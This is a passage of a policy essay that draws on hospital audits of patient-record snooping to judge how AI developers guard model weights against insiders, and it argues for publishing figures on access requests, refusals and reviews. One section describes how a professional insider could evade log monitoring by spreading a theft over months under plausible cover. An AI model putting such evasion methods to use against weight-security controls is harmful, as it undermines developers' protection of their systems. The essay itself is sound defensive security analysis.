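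The Dutch regulator asked Haga how many patients' logs the hospital had checked, and learned more from the answer than from the written policy. The same kind of question would also be useful for AI developers, whose public documents mostly describe controls. Outsiders would learn more if a company published how many requests for weights it received last year, how many the second person refused, and how many someone reviewed afterwards. These figures would reveal little that could help a thief. If a company reported 20,000 requests and no refusals, readers might suspect that its approvers weren't examining requests closely.

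### Amateurs and professionals

These lessons come from organizations that mostly catch careless amateurs. A nurse who looks up a celebrity under her own name, on a night when she has no reason to, is easy to spot. A professional spy would take a job that requires access to the weights, give plausible reasons for each request, spread the theft over months and know roughly what the monitors look for. The log would show a series of approved sessions. No hospital study has measured how well anyone detects such a person, and confirmed hospital cases overrepresent careless snoopers. Anthropic says its standard doesn't cover this kind of insider.

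The objection is right that the detection rates from Boston, the 95 percent from the email trial and the audit rates calculated for Vanderbilt are almost no guide to a trained agent. It is also a reason to put most effort into controls that don't depend on detection, such as giving fewer people access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave.

The difference between amateurs and professionals matters less for the findings about unread logs, because a log that nobody reads catches neither. A hospital that takes four years to notice someone like Jackson has little chance of catching a professional, although catching amateurs quickly wouldn't show that it could catch professionals too.

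The two kinds of insider are also harder to separate than the objection assumes. A foreign government can pay or threaten an ordinary engineer who already works at the company, instead of training an agent and getting them hired. Anthropic lists the coercion of employees among the attacks it considers. An engineer recruited this way may behave like a nervous amateur. The registrar who sold crash victims' details in the chiropractic scheme was an ordinary hospital employee working for organized buyers. Ding, whom the jury found to have acted for China's benefit, carelessly put the documents in a personal account with Google, his own employer, where a routine check could have found them if anyone had made one.

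Ding got caught, so his carelessness is poor evidence about insiders who haven't been. A developer that reads every request and finds nothing wrong can conclude only that no careless insider has stolen anything. It would need to pay only a few reviewers to learn this.
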